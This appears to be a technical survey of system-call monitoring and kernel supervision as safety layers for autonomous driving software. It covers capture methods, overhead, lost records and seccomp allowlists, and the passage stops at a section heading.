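# Runtime system-call monitoring as a safety layer for autonomous driving software

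## Driving software, its operating system and the case for watching the calls between them

Runtime system-call monitoring means watching the requests that driving software makes to the operating system while the vehicle drives, and raising an alarm when those requests look wrong. A program makes these requests, called system calls, to read a sensor, send a message, obtain memory or start another program. The kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, carries them out. Ordinary programs cannot operate devices or the network on their own, so most of what they do to the outside world goes through system calls.

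Two kinds of monitor work at or near the boundary between driving software and its operating system. A call monitor checks the driving software by watching its system calls, since a hijacked or crashing program will often make different calls from a healthy one. A kernel supervisor checks the operating system. It runs outside the kernel and examines what the kernel does to a safety application's memory and processor state, so that a function such as emergency braking need not depend on the kernel being correct.

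### The layers of a driving computer

Driving software turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration commands. Autoware, an open-source driving stack, is a common research example. *Guardauto* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), which presents a framework for protecting Autoware at runtime, divides it into eight components: sensing, data loading (which supplies the maps), localization, data fusion, object tracking, path planning, motion planning and path following. Sensing, fusion and tracking make up perception. Localization estimates where the vehicle is, the planners choose a route and a trajectory, and path following handles control by computing the commands sent to the actuators over the vehicle's internal network. These components run as processes, which are running programs that each have their own region of memory. *Multi-IF* (Cheng, Bai and colleagues, 2020), which describes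 a call monitor from the same project, reports more than 270,000 lines of code for Autoware and more than 240,000 for the main modules of Baidu's Apollo stack.

The processes communicate through middleware, a layer between applications and the operating system that provides services such as message passing. Autoware uses ROS, the Robot Operating System, which is middleware despite its name. A ROS process, or node, publishes messages on a named topic, and other nodes subscribe to it. In the current version, ROS 2, the messages travel over a communication standard called DDS. *LLMSec-AV* (2026), a study of weaknesses in Autoware's code, points out that malformed, delayed or absent messages may affect how the vehicle behaves. Delays also matter in normal operation. *DAVOS* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a new vehicle operating system, cites a measured mean of 522 milliseconds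 from perception to decision on a vehicle running Autoware, including 369 milliseconds for ROS 2 message passing. A car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in 522 milliseconds.

ROS 2 does little to supervise the programs that use it. *A Comparison of ROS 2 and AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform* (2026), which checked both against requirements collected from industry, found that ROS 2 has no central fault manager, no centralized safety reaction and no monitoring of execution-time limits. Developers who want these functions in a ROS 2 vehicle have to add them from outside ROS 2.

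The kernel sits below the middleware and allocates processor time, memory and devices. The processor enforces the separation between applications and the kernel. Application code runs in user space, in a restricted mode, while kernel code runs in a privileged mode with full access to the machine. Some vehicles add a hypervisor between the kernel and the hardware. It divides one physical computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system, so that a failure in one does not easily spread to the others.

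Cars use different kernels for different jobs. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (Simon, Hammi and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of vehicle models compiled from company disclosures. QNX, a commercial real-time operating system, appears in the safety and driver-assistance column for most of them, while Linux and Android appear mainly under infotainment. The research stacks run on general-purpose systems. Experiments on Autoware therefore run on Linux, whereas a production car may well run its braking and steering functions on another operating system.

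### One position reading, from receiver to published pose

A satellite positioning (GNSS) receiver is a good example because its data takes a short path. The receiver computes its position and sends it down a serial line as text in NMEA format. In a ROS 2 system on Linux, the reading then goes through the following steps.

1. The bytes arrive at the serial port, and a device driver in the kernel stores them in kernel memory, where no application can reach them.
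2. A driver node needs them. ROS Index's *nmea_navsat_driver* describes such a node, which parses NMEA text and publishes standard position messages. Linux presents devices as files, so the node has already opened the serial port and holds a number, a file descriptor, that stands for it. It now issues a `read` call with that number and the address of an empty buffer in its own memory.
3. The processor switches to kernel mode. The kernel checks the request, copies the bytes into the buffer and returns control to the node.
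4. The node extracts latitude and longitude from the text. This is ordinary computation in its own memory and needs no system call.
5. The node publishes a message containing the position. With ordinary network transport, the middleware hands it to the kernel through a socket, the operating system's interface for communication, and the receiving process collects it with a call of its own.
6. A second node turns the reading into a pose, that is, a position and orientation of the vehicle. The reading describes the antenna, which may sit on the roof some way from the vehicle's reference point, so the node described in Autoware Foundation's *autoware_gnss_poser* applies a coordinate transformation before it publishes the result. Where it cannot obtain the transformation, it outputs the antenna's pose uncorrected.

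The switch in step 3 is the system call. *Preliminary assessment of Linux for safety related systems* (Pierce, 2002) describes how it works on the Intel processors of the time. The program puts the call's number in one register and the other parameters, which may include memory addresses, in the remaining registers, then executes a special instruction that starts a kernel function. Newer processors have faster instructions for the same purpose. Programmers rarely write these steps by hand. They use a library function such as `open`, which may make one system call, several, or in some cases none.

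A call trace is the time-ordered list of calls that a program or partition makes during a period. On the kernel used in *Multi-IF*, `read` is number 0, `write` is 1 and `gettimeofday`, which fetches the time, is 96. In its simplest form, a trace is a string of these numbers. The older Autoware version in that study handled the GNSS conversion mainly in one program, *nmea2tfpose*, and Cheng and colleagues recorded an average of 1,274 calls per second from its partition in normal operation. A trace of call numbers shows that the program read and sent something, and in what order, but it does not contain the latitude.

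### Faults, failures and integrity levels

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one. A failure occurs when a component can no longer do what its designers intended. Suppose a technician enters the wrong antenna offset in a configuration file. The wrong offset is a fault. If it shifts the computed pose one metre to the left, that discrepancy is an error, and localization fails when it delivers the pose to the planner. The bad pose is in turn a fault for the planner. If the vehicle never uses that antenna, the wrong offset is still a fault but causes no error.

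ISO 26262 is the main international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Engineers list the hazardous events a malfunction could cause and rate each one for severity of injury (S1 to S3), how often the driving situation occurs (exposure, E1 to E4) and how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm (controllability, C1 to C3). The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. Adding their digits reproduces the standard's table: ten gives ASIL D, nine gives C, eight B and seven A. Lower totals are labelled QM, for quality management, and carry no safety requirement under the standard. Unintended full braking on a motorway would score high on all three scales. The Shape of Code's *A safety-critical certification of the Linux kernel* (2025)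 gives brake-light control as an example of ASIL B.

The safety requirements then inherit the hazard's level, as do the hardware and software that implement them. A higher level requires more demanding development and more evidence. A runtime monitor may serve as a safety mechanism, which is a technical measure that detects or controls faults to reach or keep a safe state. When software of different levels shares a computer, the developer must show freedom from interference, meaning that no failure can spread from one element to another in a way that violates a safety requirement. A common concern is that a music player could overwrite the memory of a braking function.

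IEC 61508 is older and more general than ISO 26262. It covers electronic safety systems in all industries and uses Safety Integrity Levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. These levels resemble those in ISO 26262 but do not convert to them exactly.

### Calls as evidence about the driving software

Driving software is hard to check because it is large, it contains learned models whose outputs are difficult to predict, and a vehicle does not repeat its motion exactly even on the same road. Cheng and colleagues therefore argue against comparing the software's behaviour with a written specification, since nobody can easily say which deviations are normal. They also object to earlier monitors for robotic vehicles that need either a list of errors in advance or a detailed analysis of source code and binaries, because neither approach scales well to driving software.

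Monitoring system calls avoids much of the trouble. The kernel fixes the list of possible calls, whatever program is running and however it works inside. The Ubuntu kernel in the *Multi-IF* study, version 4.4.108, had 326. The monitor needs no source code and no changes to the application, so there is no monitoring code inside the program to alert an intruder. Driving programs also repeat a cycle of reading, computing and publishing many times a second, which gives the monitor a normal pattern to compare against.

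The comparison is still difficult with a finite vocabulary, because 326 calls can form more than 34 million sequences of three. A single call means little by itself, since healthy and malicious programs both read and write. Pierce calls operating systems in general very "stateful", because their response to a call depends heavily on the earlier calls of all the running processes. A monitor that only counted which calls occur would therefore discard much of the information in a trace.

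Carmakers' frequent software updates are another part of the case, because a monitor that took weeks to prepare for each release would never catch up. The list of calls and the method survive an update of the driving software, but the model of normal behaviour may not, because a new version of a program or one of its libraries can make different calls. Cheng and colleagues accept this and aim to keep retraining to a matter of minutes on a desktop-class processor. Someone still has to run the new version under clean conditions and collect enough normal traces, and a rare but harmless manoeuvre missing from those traces may later set off a false alarm.

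### The kernel as a source of failure

All of this assumes that the kernel can be trusted. *Guardauto*, by Cheng and colleagues, explicitly makes this assumption about both the host kernel and the hypervisor. If a kernel copied the wrong bytes into the GNSS driver's buffer, the program would keep making its usual calls and publish a wrong position, and the trace would look normal.

More than twenty years ago, three British authorities, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the Ministry of Defence and the Civil Aviation Authority, sponsored Pierce's assessment of Linux's trustworthiness, which HSE published as research report 011. The assessment covered version 2.4 of the kernel, as found in an ordinary distribution. Pierce reasons that because the operating system sits between the application and the hardware, a safety application cannot protect itself against failures in Linux proper without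 help from the hardware. It can protect itself against failures in the window system, which is just another program.

He sets three criteria. Designers must know the operating system's behaviour precisely enough that no hazard arises from misunderstanding it. That behaviour must suit the application. The operating system must also be reliable enough for the required integrity level.

Linux did poorly on the first criterion. Pierce found no single document that defined its behaviour, and he judged typical Unix manual pages to lack the precision that safety work needs. Its suitability depended on timing. Linux kept the memory of different processes apart quite well, but it gave weak guarantees about when a process would get the processor. Its timer ticked every 10 milliseconds, large parts of the kernel could not be interrupted, and there seemed to be no defence against a device that flooded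 the processor with interrupts. An exception in the kernel generally stopped the kernel and every application. Pierce concluded that Linux did not suit systems with hard deadlines of a few milliseconds. The timing figures date from 2002, and the kernel has changed a great deal since.

The reliability evidence was thin. Pierce's company had seen a mean time between failures of more than 30,000 hours, perhaps approaching 50,000, but SIL 1 required 100,000. He then used a prediction model that takes only the operating time so far and the number of remaining defects. He assumed 100 defects and 20,000 machines running for a year, which makes about 175 million hours of operation, or 1.75 million for every defect. The model predicted a mean time between failures well above a million hours, within the range for SIL 2. Pierce acknowledged the weakness of this method, which is that nobody knows how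 many defects remain until they have found them. He concluded that Linux would be broadly acceptable for many SIL 1 and SIL 2 applications, that certification to SIL 3 might be possible with a proper specification, more testing and code inspection, and that SIL 4 was unlikely. He estimated that the initial certification work would take six to eight person-years.

The assessment also contains a method for working out how an operating system can fail an application. It builds on ARINC 653, an avionics standard for the interface between operating system and applications. Researchers at the University of York had tried analysing the failure of each system call in isolation and found that the results did not help much in assessing a whole system of cooperating processes. Pierce therefore works from the top down. He names six functions that a safety application needs:

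- secure and timely flow of data to and from applications and devices
- controlled access to the processor
- secure data storage and memory management
- a consistent execution state, especially after start-up
- health monitoring and failure management
- the general provision of computing resources

Twelve services, such as scheduling, initialisation and communication between partitions, support these functions. Individual calls invoke the services, and one call can contribute to several of them, so its failure can damage several functions at once.

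The analyst then applies five guidewords to each function: omission, commission, early, late and value. Pierce applies omission to the flow of data. If data never leaves its source, the sending process may not have been initialised, the scheduler may not have run it, or it may have terminated abnormally, which is a failure of the application rather than the operating system. If the data should come from a device, the device or its driver may have failed. Each cause leads to a new requirement. For example, Linux offered no watchdog timer independent of the applications, so a designer would have to add one, perhaps a hardware card that checks whether processes send the right signals in the right order at the right intervals. Pierce mentions a railway signalling system that already used such a card.

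The same terms apply to the GNSS reading. In an omission failure, the `read` call never returns. In a late failure, it returns a position the car has already left. In a value failure, it returns on time but with a corrupted digit. A value failure is the hardest to notice from outside because the sequence of calls is correct.

Pierce's route to higher integrity was to specify Linux after the fact, then test and inspect it. Elektrobit's *Linux for safety-related applications* (2024) opposes this route, though the company has an interest in doing so because it is developing the alternative. The paper argues that Linux lacks complete and reliable design information to test against, that it has a practically endless number of internal states, and that much of the work must be repeated with every kernel update. Updates are frequent, and they are one of the reasons for choosing Linux. Elektrobit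 therefore makes the safety argument for a hypervisor and a supervisor that detect when Linux endangers the safety function, rather than for Linux itself. A badly executed Linux update would then make the function stop more often, which reduces reliability but not safety.

Events have since weakened the strongest version of that argument. In May 2025 Red Hat announced that its Linux-based In-Vehicle Operating System had been certified to ASIL B under ISO 26262, after working with the certification body exida toward a goal set in 2021. According to The Shape of Code, Red Hat treated the Linux manual pages as the specification, extracted requirements from them and wrote tests, with traceability apparently still to come. Pierce had found pages of this kind too imprecise. The blog's rough estimate is 24,000 test files, with a positive and a negative test for each of about 2,000 functions and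 10,000 option values, not counting combinations.

The certificate is also limited to a safety element out of context, meaning a component assessed without knowledge of the particular vehicle or its safety goals. CentOS, the community project behind the upstream version of the system, explains that carmakers remain responsible for certifying their own implementation on their own hardware. Even so, the certificate shows that Linux can be certified for safety after the fact. Elektrobit's case now rests on the cost of keeping the evidence current through many updates and the absence so far of any certification above ASIL B for Linux itself.

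### Whether harm must pass through a privileged operation

Call monitoring rests on a premise that Cheng and colleagues take from intrusion detection on ordinary computers. They write that only running processes can harm the system and that "any damage can happen only through privileged operations". If that is right, a monitor at the kernel boundary can observe every harmful act.

The premise works well for intruders. An intruder who has taken over a program has to open files and a network connection to steal data, and has to send another service a signal or use up its resources to crash it. The malicious program in the *Multi-IF* experiments collected data on resource usage, periodically sent them to a remote server and issued further calls intended to disrupt or crash other services.

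A driving error can leave the pattern of system calls unchanged. Suppose the tracking process mistakes a cyclist for a shadow and the car does not slow down. The error occurs in arithmetic, inside the memory of a process that is working normally. The command to keep going leaves the computer through a system call, but a correct braking command would leave through the same call at the same point in the cycle. The two differ only in the contents of the message, which a plain trace does not record. Even a monitor that recorded the contents would need information about the cyclist to determine which command was right. Pierce, drawing on work by the computer scientist John Rushby, reports the same limit for partitioning, which stops faults from spreading between partitions but does not cover an application that calculates the wrong output.

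Some data also moves without system calls. In Wang and colleagues' proposed design, each camera or lidar stream gets a region of shared memory at start-up. The sensor software then writes frames into it and the application reads them, with no further system calls for that region. Such designs are meant to cut the message-passing delays described above, so making a vehicle computer faster may also leave a call monitor fewer calls to observe.

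Only some of the safety failures used to justify call monitoring would disturb a system-call trace. *Multi-IF* cites California's reports on disengagements, the occasions when a human or a fallback had to take over from the automated system, and names functional errors and system failures as their main causes. A crashed process stops making calls, and one that leaks memory keeps requesting more. But if a planner ran normally and produced a confident but wrong trajectory, the trace would look normal. The *Multi-IF* experiments used a malicious program and did not test for this kind of error.

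Other monitors check the driving directly. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes one component that checks the vehicle's behaviour against its dependability requirements and another that detects scenes unlike those in development and testing. As well as monitoring calls, *Guardauto* compares the messages on the vehicle's internal network with the commands that Autoware issued, to find injected messages. It describes detection based on the car's motion as planned work.

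A kernel supervisor is meant only to guard a safety application against interference from the kernel, so the case for it does not depend on the premise. It would not detect the error if that application computed the wrong stopping distance in intact memory.

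## Capturing system calls on a vehicle computer

A monitor can check only the system calls it captures. Where it captures them determines how much information it gets about each call, whether it can block the call, how much it slows the driving software, and whether it keeps working when the kernel crashes.

### One `read` call, from trap to return

The GNSS driver node's `read` call passes several hooks, which are points where Linux can run monitoring code. The steps below follow *Entry/exit handling for exceptions, interrupts, syscalls and KVM* in the Linux kernel documentation and the comments in the kernel source code.

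1. The node executes the trap instruction, and the processor jumps to a short stretch of entry code in the kernel. Tracing tools cannot attach here, because they depend on internal bookkeeping that the kernel has not yet set up.
2. The kernel checks a set of flags for the calling thread. If none of them asks for monitoring, it skips the hooks and goes to step 4.
3. Otherwise it runs the entry hooks in a fixed order: process tracing (`ptrace`), seccomp (which can refuse calls by rule), the system-call tracepoint and the audit system. The hooks can read the call number, the file descriptor, the buffer's address and the requested length. The buffer itself is still empty. If a hook returns -1 in place of the call number, the kernel skips the call.
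4. The kernel runs the function that does the work. A `read` may wait here until the receiver sends more bytes.
5. The exit hooks run in the opposite order, with audit first, then the tracepoint, then `ptrace`. They can read the return value, which is the number of bytes copied or an error code.
6. The kernel restores the processor's state, and the node continues.

A monitor that hooks both the entry and exit of each system call can measure how long the call took, so a late reading appears as a long gap between the two. If the `read` never returns, this monitor still has the entry record, whereas one that records only at exit would have no record of the call. *eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich) presents a Linux audit tool that saves space by recording frequent and less sensitive calls only at exit.

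Even a trace that includes call arguments would usually miss a corrupted digit in the position. For example, Sekar and colleagues log the arguments of 80 kinds of call but not the contents of the buffers that `read` and `write` use.

### Five capture methods

| Method | What it records | Can it block a call? | What happens in a kernel failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process tracing | Number, arguments, return value, thread; the tracer adds the time | Yes | The monitor stops with the kernel |
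| Tracepoints with eBPF | Number, arguments, return value, time, thread | No | The monitor stops, and records still in memory disappear |
| Linux Audit | Number, first four arguments, return value, time, process | No | The monitor stops, and records still in memory disappear |
| Hooks in a separation kernel | Number, arguments, return value, time | Not in the SYSGO prototype | It can outlast a guest system but not the separation kernel |
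| Breakpoints set from a hypervisor | Number and process, at entry | Not in *Guardauto* | It can outlast the guest kernel but not the hypervisor |

Process tracing lets one program control another. *System Call Analysis*, an entry in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of cyber-defence techniques, describes how the debugger GDB and the tool `strace` use it to follow a program's calls and, if necessary, alter them. The traced thread stops at the start and end of every call until the tracer, a separate process, lets it continue. Sekar and colleagues estimated that waking a user-level process takes about 2.9 microseconds on a 12-core desktop processor and 20.6 on an older two-core laptop chip. Two wake-ups per call would therefore add roughly 6 to 41 microseconds before the tracer did any work, a delay that is tolerable for debugging but hard to justify in a control loop.

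Tracepoints avoid this stop. eBPF, a Linux facility, runs small programs inside the kernel when an event such as a system call occurs. *eBeeMetrics* (2026), a performance-monitoring library, uses eBPF because it requires no changes to the kernel or the application. Before loading an eBPF program, the kernel verifies that it accesses memory safely and contains no loops, so a faulty monitor should not be able to crash or hang the machine. The program copies details of the call into a buffer that a user-level process reads. A program attached to a tracepoint can only observe the call. Linux's security hooks also allow eBPF programs to deny an operation, but Ubuntu and some other distributions disable that option by default.

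The overhead per call depends heavily on how the eBPF program passes its records to the reader. The simplest design queues each record separately and wakes the reader every time, which took 3.7 microseconds per call on the 12-core machine. Sekar and colleagues instead collect 100 records in a buffer private to each processor core, queue them as one message, and wake the reader once every eight messages. This reduces the time for queuing and waking to about 0.01 microseconds per call, not counting the time to write the record itself.

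Developers can also place tracepoints in the middleware. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes `ros2_tracing`, which records when nodes publish messages and run callbacks. Each tracepoint adds microseconds, and mean message latency rises by less than 15%. These records show which message a `write` belonged to, which a system-call trace does not, but they cover only ROS 2. *BA-TRACE* (2026) combines them with logs from AUTOSAR Adaptive, the car industry's standard platform for high-performance vehicle computers, to follow a message across both systems. It presents the result as an aid to diagnosis and timing analysis, not as proof that the system behaves safely.

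The older audit system uses a hook that compares each call with a list of rules and, if one matches, puts a record in a kernel buffer. Two background processes later move the records to disk. Sekar and colleagues found that it slowed a benchmark of repeated program launches about fivefold and a simulated mail server about eightfold. Microsoft's Linux security product, Defender for Endpoint, no longer supports the audit system as an event source and uses eBPF instead.

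If the monitored kernel crashes, all three Linux methods stop with it, and any records still in memory are lost. Those records would be the most useful ones for explaining the crash. Sekar and colleagues stopped benchmarks at random moments and found that existing tools had yet to write out an average of about 52,000 to 435,000 records, depending on the tool and benchmark. They were concerned about an intruder erasing the evidence, but a kernel crash would erase the same records.

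### The SYSGO study of a separation kernel

A separation kernel is a small kernel that mainly keeps partitions apart. PikeOS, made by the German company SYSGO, is a separation kernel that also serves as a real-time operating system and a hypervisor, and it complies with avionics and railway safety standards. In *System Calls Instrumentation for Intrusion Detection in Embedded Mixed-Criticality Systems*, Kadar, Tverdyshev and Fohler (2019), two of whom worked for SYSGO, measured the overhead of capturing system calls on PikeOS. A mixed-criticality system runs important software, such as a car's lighting control, on the same computer as unimportant software, such as its infotainment.

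Kadar and colleagues added two hooks to every system-call handler in PikeOS. The entry hook writes the call's type and parameters to the current processor core's buffer, and the exit hook writes the return value. A collector program on another core fetches the records and formats them for a detector. They had not yet built the detector, so their measurements cover only the capture of system calls.

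The hooks were timed 1,000 times on an NXP embedded board for each of five common system calls, including memory mapping and communication between threads. They added 240 to 760 nanoseconds per call, with an average of 376. The clock advanced in steps of 40 nanoseconds, so the individual values are coarse. Multiplying the number of calls each workload made by the added time per call gave an estimate of its total overhead.

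| Workload | Calls per second | Average overhead | Overhead at 760 ns per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle Linux guest | 27 | 0.001% | 0.002% |
| Native network server, busy | 552 | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| Linux benchmark suite (UnixBench) | 4,800 | 0.18% | 0.37% |
| POSIX network server | 11,598 | 0.44% | 0.88% |
| Linux process listing (`ps`) | 225,877 | 8.5% | 17% |

The range spans four orders of magnitude, although the overhead per call hardly changes. The `ps` figure comes from a run of about ten milliseconds, so it reflects a burst rather than a sustained load. Programs written directly for PikeOS made few calls even when they used the network, which is promising for small control applications. A driving stack on Linux is probably closer to the middle rows.

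*Safety & Security Monitoring Convergence at the Dawn of Open Hardware*, a survey by Girbal, Le Rhun and colleagues from the aerospace and defence company Thales, also concludes that the total overhead depends heavily on the application. It describes a monitor for avionics software that recorded calls to the ARINC 653 interface and made them take 2.7% longer. Full traces used a lot of memory, and keeping only the calls related to communication produced a better classifier, so capturing less can improve a monitor as well as reduce its overhead.

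### Observation from the hypervisor

The PikeOS hooks record the service requests that a modified version of Linux makes to PikeOS. An unmodified Linux that uses the processor's virtualization features handles its own system calls without involving the PikeOS hypervisor. Kadar and colleagues' prototype does not monitor such guests.

Cheng and colleagues captured system calls in *Guardauto* by setting breakpoints. Their monitor runs in the privileged management partition of the Xen hypervisor. It uses a symbol map of the guest's kernel to find the address where each system call begins, and writes a breakpoint instruction there. When a program in the guest makes a call, the breakpoint transfers control to the hypervisor, which notifies the monitor. The monitor then reads the guest's registers to identify the call and the process. They captured the traces for *Multi-IF* the same way.

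An intruder who controls the guest cannot simply kill a monitor that runs outside it. If the guest's kernel crashes, the monitor keeps running and can detect that the calls have stopped. However, the symbol map must match the guest's kernel exactly, so each kernel update needs a new map. The monitor also still relies on the guest's own data structures to identify which processes exist.

The overhead of breakpoint capture on a driving computer is uncertain. With *Guardauto* switched on, the mean delay of localization messages rose from 0.38 to 0.61 milliseconds. That increase covers the whole framework, including the extra network hops between partitions, so it does not measure the delay per call. Kadar and colleagues cite a 2004 monitor for Linux virtual machines whose overhead ranged from 3% to 77% depending on the program. That overhead included detection as well as capture, and the monitor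 used a hypervisor running on top of an ordinary operating system, an arrangement poorly suited to embedded computers.

### Calls per second times cost per call

Capture uses a share of one processor core equal to the number of calls per second times the microseconds added per call, divided by a million. Cheng and colleagues recorded 1,274 calls per second from the GNSS partition. At the PikeOS average of 0.376 microseconds per call, capturing them would take 479 microseconds of every second, or 0.05% of a core. At the PikeOS maximum of 0.76 microseconds, it would take 0.1%.

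The simple eBPF design takes 3.7 microseconds per call and would use 0.47% of a core. On the older laptop chip, it takes about 22.9 microseconds per call and would use 2.9%. These estimates are rough because the call rate comes from Linux on a workstation and the per-call times come from other machines. They suggest that capture would use little processor time for a light partition like this one under any of these designs. For a program making 13,500 calls per second, capture at 3.7 microseconds per call would use 5% of a core.

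### Average overhead and worst-case delay

Monitoring overhead expressed as a percentage of a core is a poor guide for control software, which has to finish its work on time in every cycle. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, runs its stabilization loop up to 400 times a second, which leaves 2.5 milliseconds per cycle. If monitoring adds 1% on average, it might add 25 microseconds to each cycle, which would probably do no harm. But it might instead add nothing to 99 cycles and 2.5 milliseconds to the hundredth, causing the loop to miss its deadline.

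In the GNSS example from the *Guardauto* experiments, position messages left the localization partition about every 75 milliseconds. If the system calls were spread evenly, there would be about 96 per message. If all of them lay on the message's path, capturing them would delay the message by 36 microseconds at the PikeOS average, 73 microseconds at the PikeOS maximum and 2.2 milliseconds at the laptop figure.

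For critical software, Kadar and colleagues propose including the time spent capturing system calls in the worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take to run. Engineers of real-time systems already have to estimate this figure. Kadar and colleagues use the average capture time only for software without deadlines.

Kadar and colleagues also found that capture can delay a program that makes no system calls. PikeOS gives each partition its own time slots, but it cannot interrupt most short system calls. If an unimportant program makes a call just before its slot ends, the next program has to wait for the call to finish, and the hooks make that wait up to 760 nanoseconds longer. A critical program that received the processor 1,000 times a second, late by the full 760 nanoseconds each time, would lose 0.76 milliseconds per second. An attacker could try to cause these delays with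 a program that only makes system calls. The researchers concede that PikeOS no longer guarantees isolation in time when their hooks are in place. The loss is small, but freedom from interference depends on a limit that developers can defend, and 760 nanoseconds is only the longest added delay the researchers measured.

Linux has the same difficulty on a larger scale. According to a Linux Plumbers Conference abstract, tests of real-time Linux typically find maximum scheduling delays between a few microseconds and 250 microseconds, depending on the hardware. Longer delays than those observed in testing may be possible. Bansal, Kandikuppa and colleagues (2022) adapt Linux Audit to real-time systems in *Ellipsis*. They consider Linux, Linux Audit and their modified version unsuitable for hard deadlines, where a single miss counts as a failure, but acceptable for systems that can tolerate an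 occasional miss. A follow-up, *System Auditing for Real-Time Systems*, argues that designers need to integrate auditing into the real-time schedule.

### Lost records, late records and polling

Capture tools can also lose calls. Bansal and colleagues ran ArduPilot's control software on a Raspberry Pi 4 with real-time Linux and used its audit system to record six kinds of system call. They ran the main loop 100,000 times at each of four rates. The audit system lost no records at 100 cycles per second, but it lost some at 200, 300 and 400. The kernel buffer held 50,000 records, about six times the default, and the machine crashed or hung with a larger one. The buffer was nearly full for most of the run because the background process that empties it has no real-time priority and did not get enough processor time.

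Their remedy uses the regularity of control software. Before deployment, *Ellipsis* learns the usual sequences of calls for each task, along with their arguments and timing. When a cycle matches one of these templates, the kernel stores a single record instead of every call. Otherwise, it stores them all. The modified system lost no records at any of the four rates and never used more than 2% of the buffer. A version that also merges repeated matches reduced the average time overhead of auditing by 10% and the highest observed overhead by 30%. However, an attack or fault that produces many unfamiliar calls eliminates these savings when the records are most needed. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that no design can guarantee keeping every record if an attacker can generate unlimited calls.

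An overloaded capture tool can drop records or slow down the program it monitors. In Sekar and colleagues' mail-server benchmark, two research tools dropped about 66% and 98% of events, while Linux Audit dropped none but slowed the program eightfold. On a vehicle, a slowdown can cause missed deadlines, and dropped records can mislead the detector. If a program calls `read`, `gettimeofday` and `write` and the middle record is lost, the detector receives a sequence that the program never produced and may raise a false alarm. The lost record may also have been the only sign of an intrusion. A monitor therefore needs to count its lost records and treat an incomplete trace as unreliable.

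Batching reduces the overhead of eBPF capture but delays reporting. With 100 records per message and a wake-up every eight messages, a program making 1,274 calls per second would need 0.63 seconds to trigger one wake-up. A car at 50 km/h travels almost nine metres in that time. Sekar and colleagues limit the delay by passing on partly filled batches after about 16 milliseconds and sending sensitive calls, such as `execve` (which starts a new program), to the reader immediately.

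Some monitors check the system's state at intervals instead of recording events as they occur. *Guardauto* polls the list of running processes this way, in addition to capturing calls. A malicious process that starts and exits between two checks never appears in the list, although its calls appear in the trace. Polling more often makes such misses less likely but takes more processor time. Bansal and colleagues faced a similar tradeoff when they checked every two seconds how full the audit buffer was. They knew they could miss short peaks, but checking more often changed the timing of the autopilot they were measuring. They instead repeated the runs to find the smallest buffer that lost no records, which was 2,500 records for *Ellipsis* and 1,500 for the version that merges repeated matches.

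## Checking calls against written rules

A monitor can compare a trace with rules that engineers write before the vehicle drives. These rules can specify which calls a program may make, how much memory it may use, or in what order and how quickly it must act. Each alarm identifies the broken rule, so an engineer can check whether the alarm was right. The monitor cannot catch a failure that breaks none of the rules.

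### Permitted calls and seccomp

Seccomp, one of the Linux entry hooks, can enforce a list of permitted calls. In *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems*, Zhan, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to set it up. A program can load the filter itself, or a launcher can load it and then start the program, which inherits the restriction. The kernel runs the filter at every call and refuses unlisted calls. It can instead allow and log them, which is useful for trying out a new list.

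A list for the GNSS driver node would include `read`, `write` and the socket calls that the middleware needs. It would leave out `execve`, because the driver has no reason to start another program. If an intruder took over the node and tried to open a command shell, the kernel would refuse the call and could log it as an alarm. An intruder who only sent false positions through the existing socket would need no calls outside the list.

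Seccomp can also check some arguments. For example, it can let a program open files for reading but not for writing. However, it cannot follow pointers, and a program passes a file name to the kernel as a pointer to text in the program's memory. Seccomp alone therefore cannot limit the driver node to opening the serial port.

Even simple argument limits reduce the number of kernel functions a compromised program can reach, which gives it fewer chances to exploit a kernel bug. Zhan and colleagues traced 299 kernel functions that `socket` calls used when their arguments were unrestricted. Allowing only sockets that communicate within the machine reduced the number to 214.

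General-purpose lists permit far more than most programs need. In *B-Side*, Thévenon, Nguetchouang and colleagues (2024) note that Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, blocks only 43 of more than 350 calls by default. Android blocks 17 of 271. A driving process needs its own list, and writing one by hand requires detailed knowledge of the program and its libraries.

### Lists from binaries and lists from test runs

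Static analysis derives the list without running the program. Thévenon and colleagues built B-Side, a tool that does this using only the compiled program.

1. It converts the machine code into readable instructions and reconstructs the control-flow graph, a map of the paths that execution can take.
2. It finds every instruction that makes a system call. The call's number must be in a particular register at that moment, so the tool has to work out which values the register could hold.
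3. It searches backwards from the instruction for the places that could have set the number.
4. It follows those paths forwards by symbolic execution, which uses symbols in place of unknown inputs. This lets it track the number even if the program stores it in memory along the way.

Wrapper functions can make the list much too long. A wrapper takes a call number as an argument and makes that call. A tool that starts from the system-call instruction inside the wrapper will find every call that any part of the program could request. B-Side detects wrappers and starts from the places that use them. It found an average of 43 calls per program across 557 Debian Linux programs, compared with 271 for Chestnut and 95 for SysFilter, two earlier tools.

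A short list is useless if it omits a call that the program needs. Static analysis can miss calls when a program chooses at runtime which function to run next. B-Side compensates by assuming that the program could then run any function whose address it stores, which makes the list longer. The tool missed no calls in its validation tests, but Thévenon and colleagues do not claim that it will find every call in every program. ROS 2 can also load components into a running process, so an analyst has to include every library that might be loaded this way.

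The alternative is to record the calls a program makes during tests and permit only those. Such a list is often too narrow because tests rarely cover every path. The GNSS node might need a particular call to reset the serial port after the receiver disconnects. If the receiver never disconnected during testing, the filter would block that call.

An observed list can also permit too many calls. A process makes calls at start-up to load libraries, open devices and create threads, and a single list keeps those calls available for the rest of the drive. Developers can use separate lists for start-up and normal operation. B-Side can divide a program into phases and identify the calls that lead from one phase to the next, although in one example this removed only 11 to 13% of the permitted call types.

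Developers can combine the two methods by taking the static list as the outer limit and using test runs to find listed calls that never occurred. An engineer then has to decide whether each unused call is unnecessary or belongs to a rare but important code path.

### A rule for a 10-millisecond control cycle

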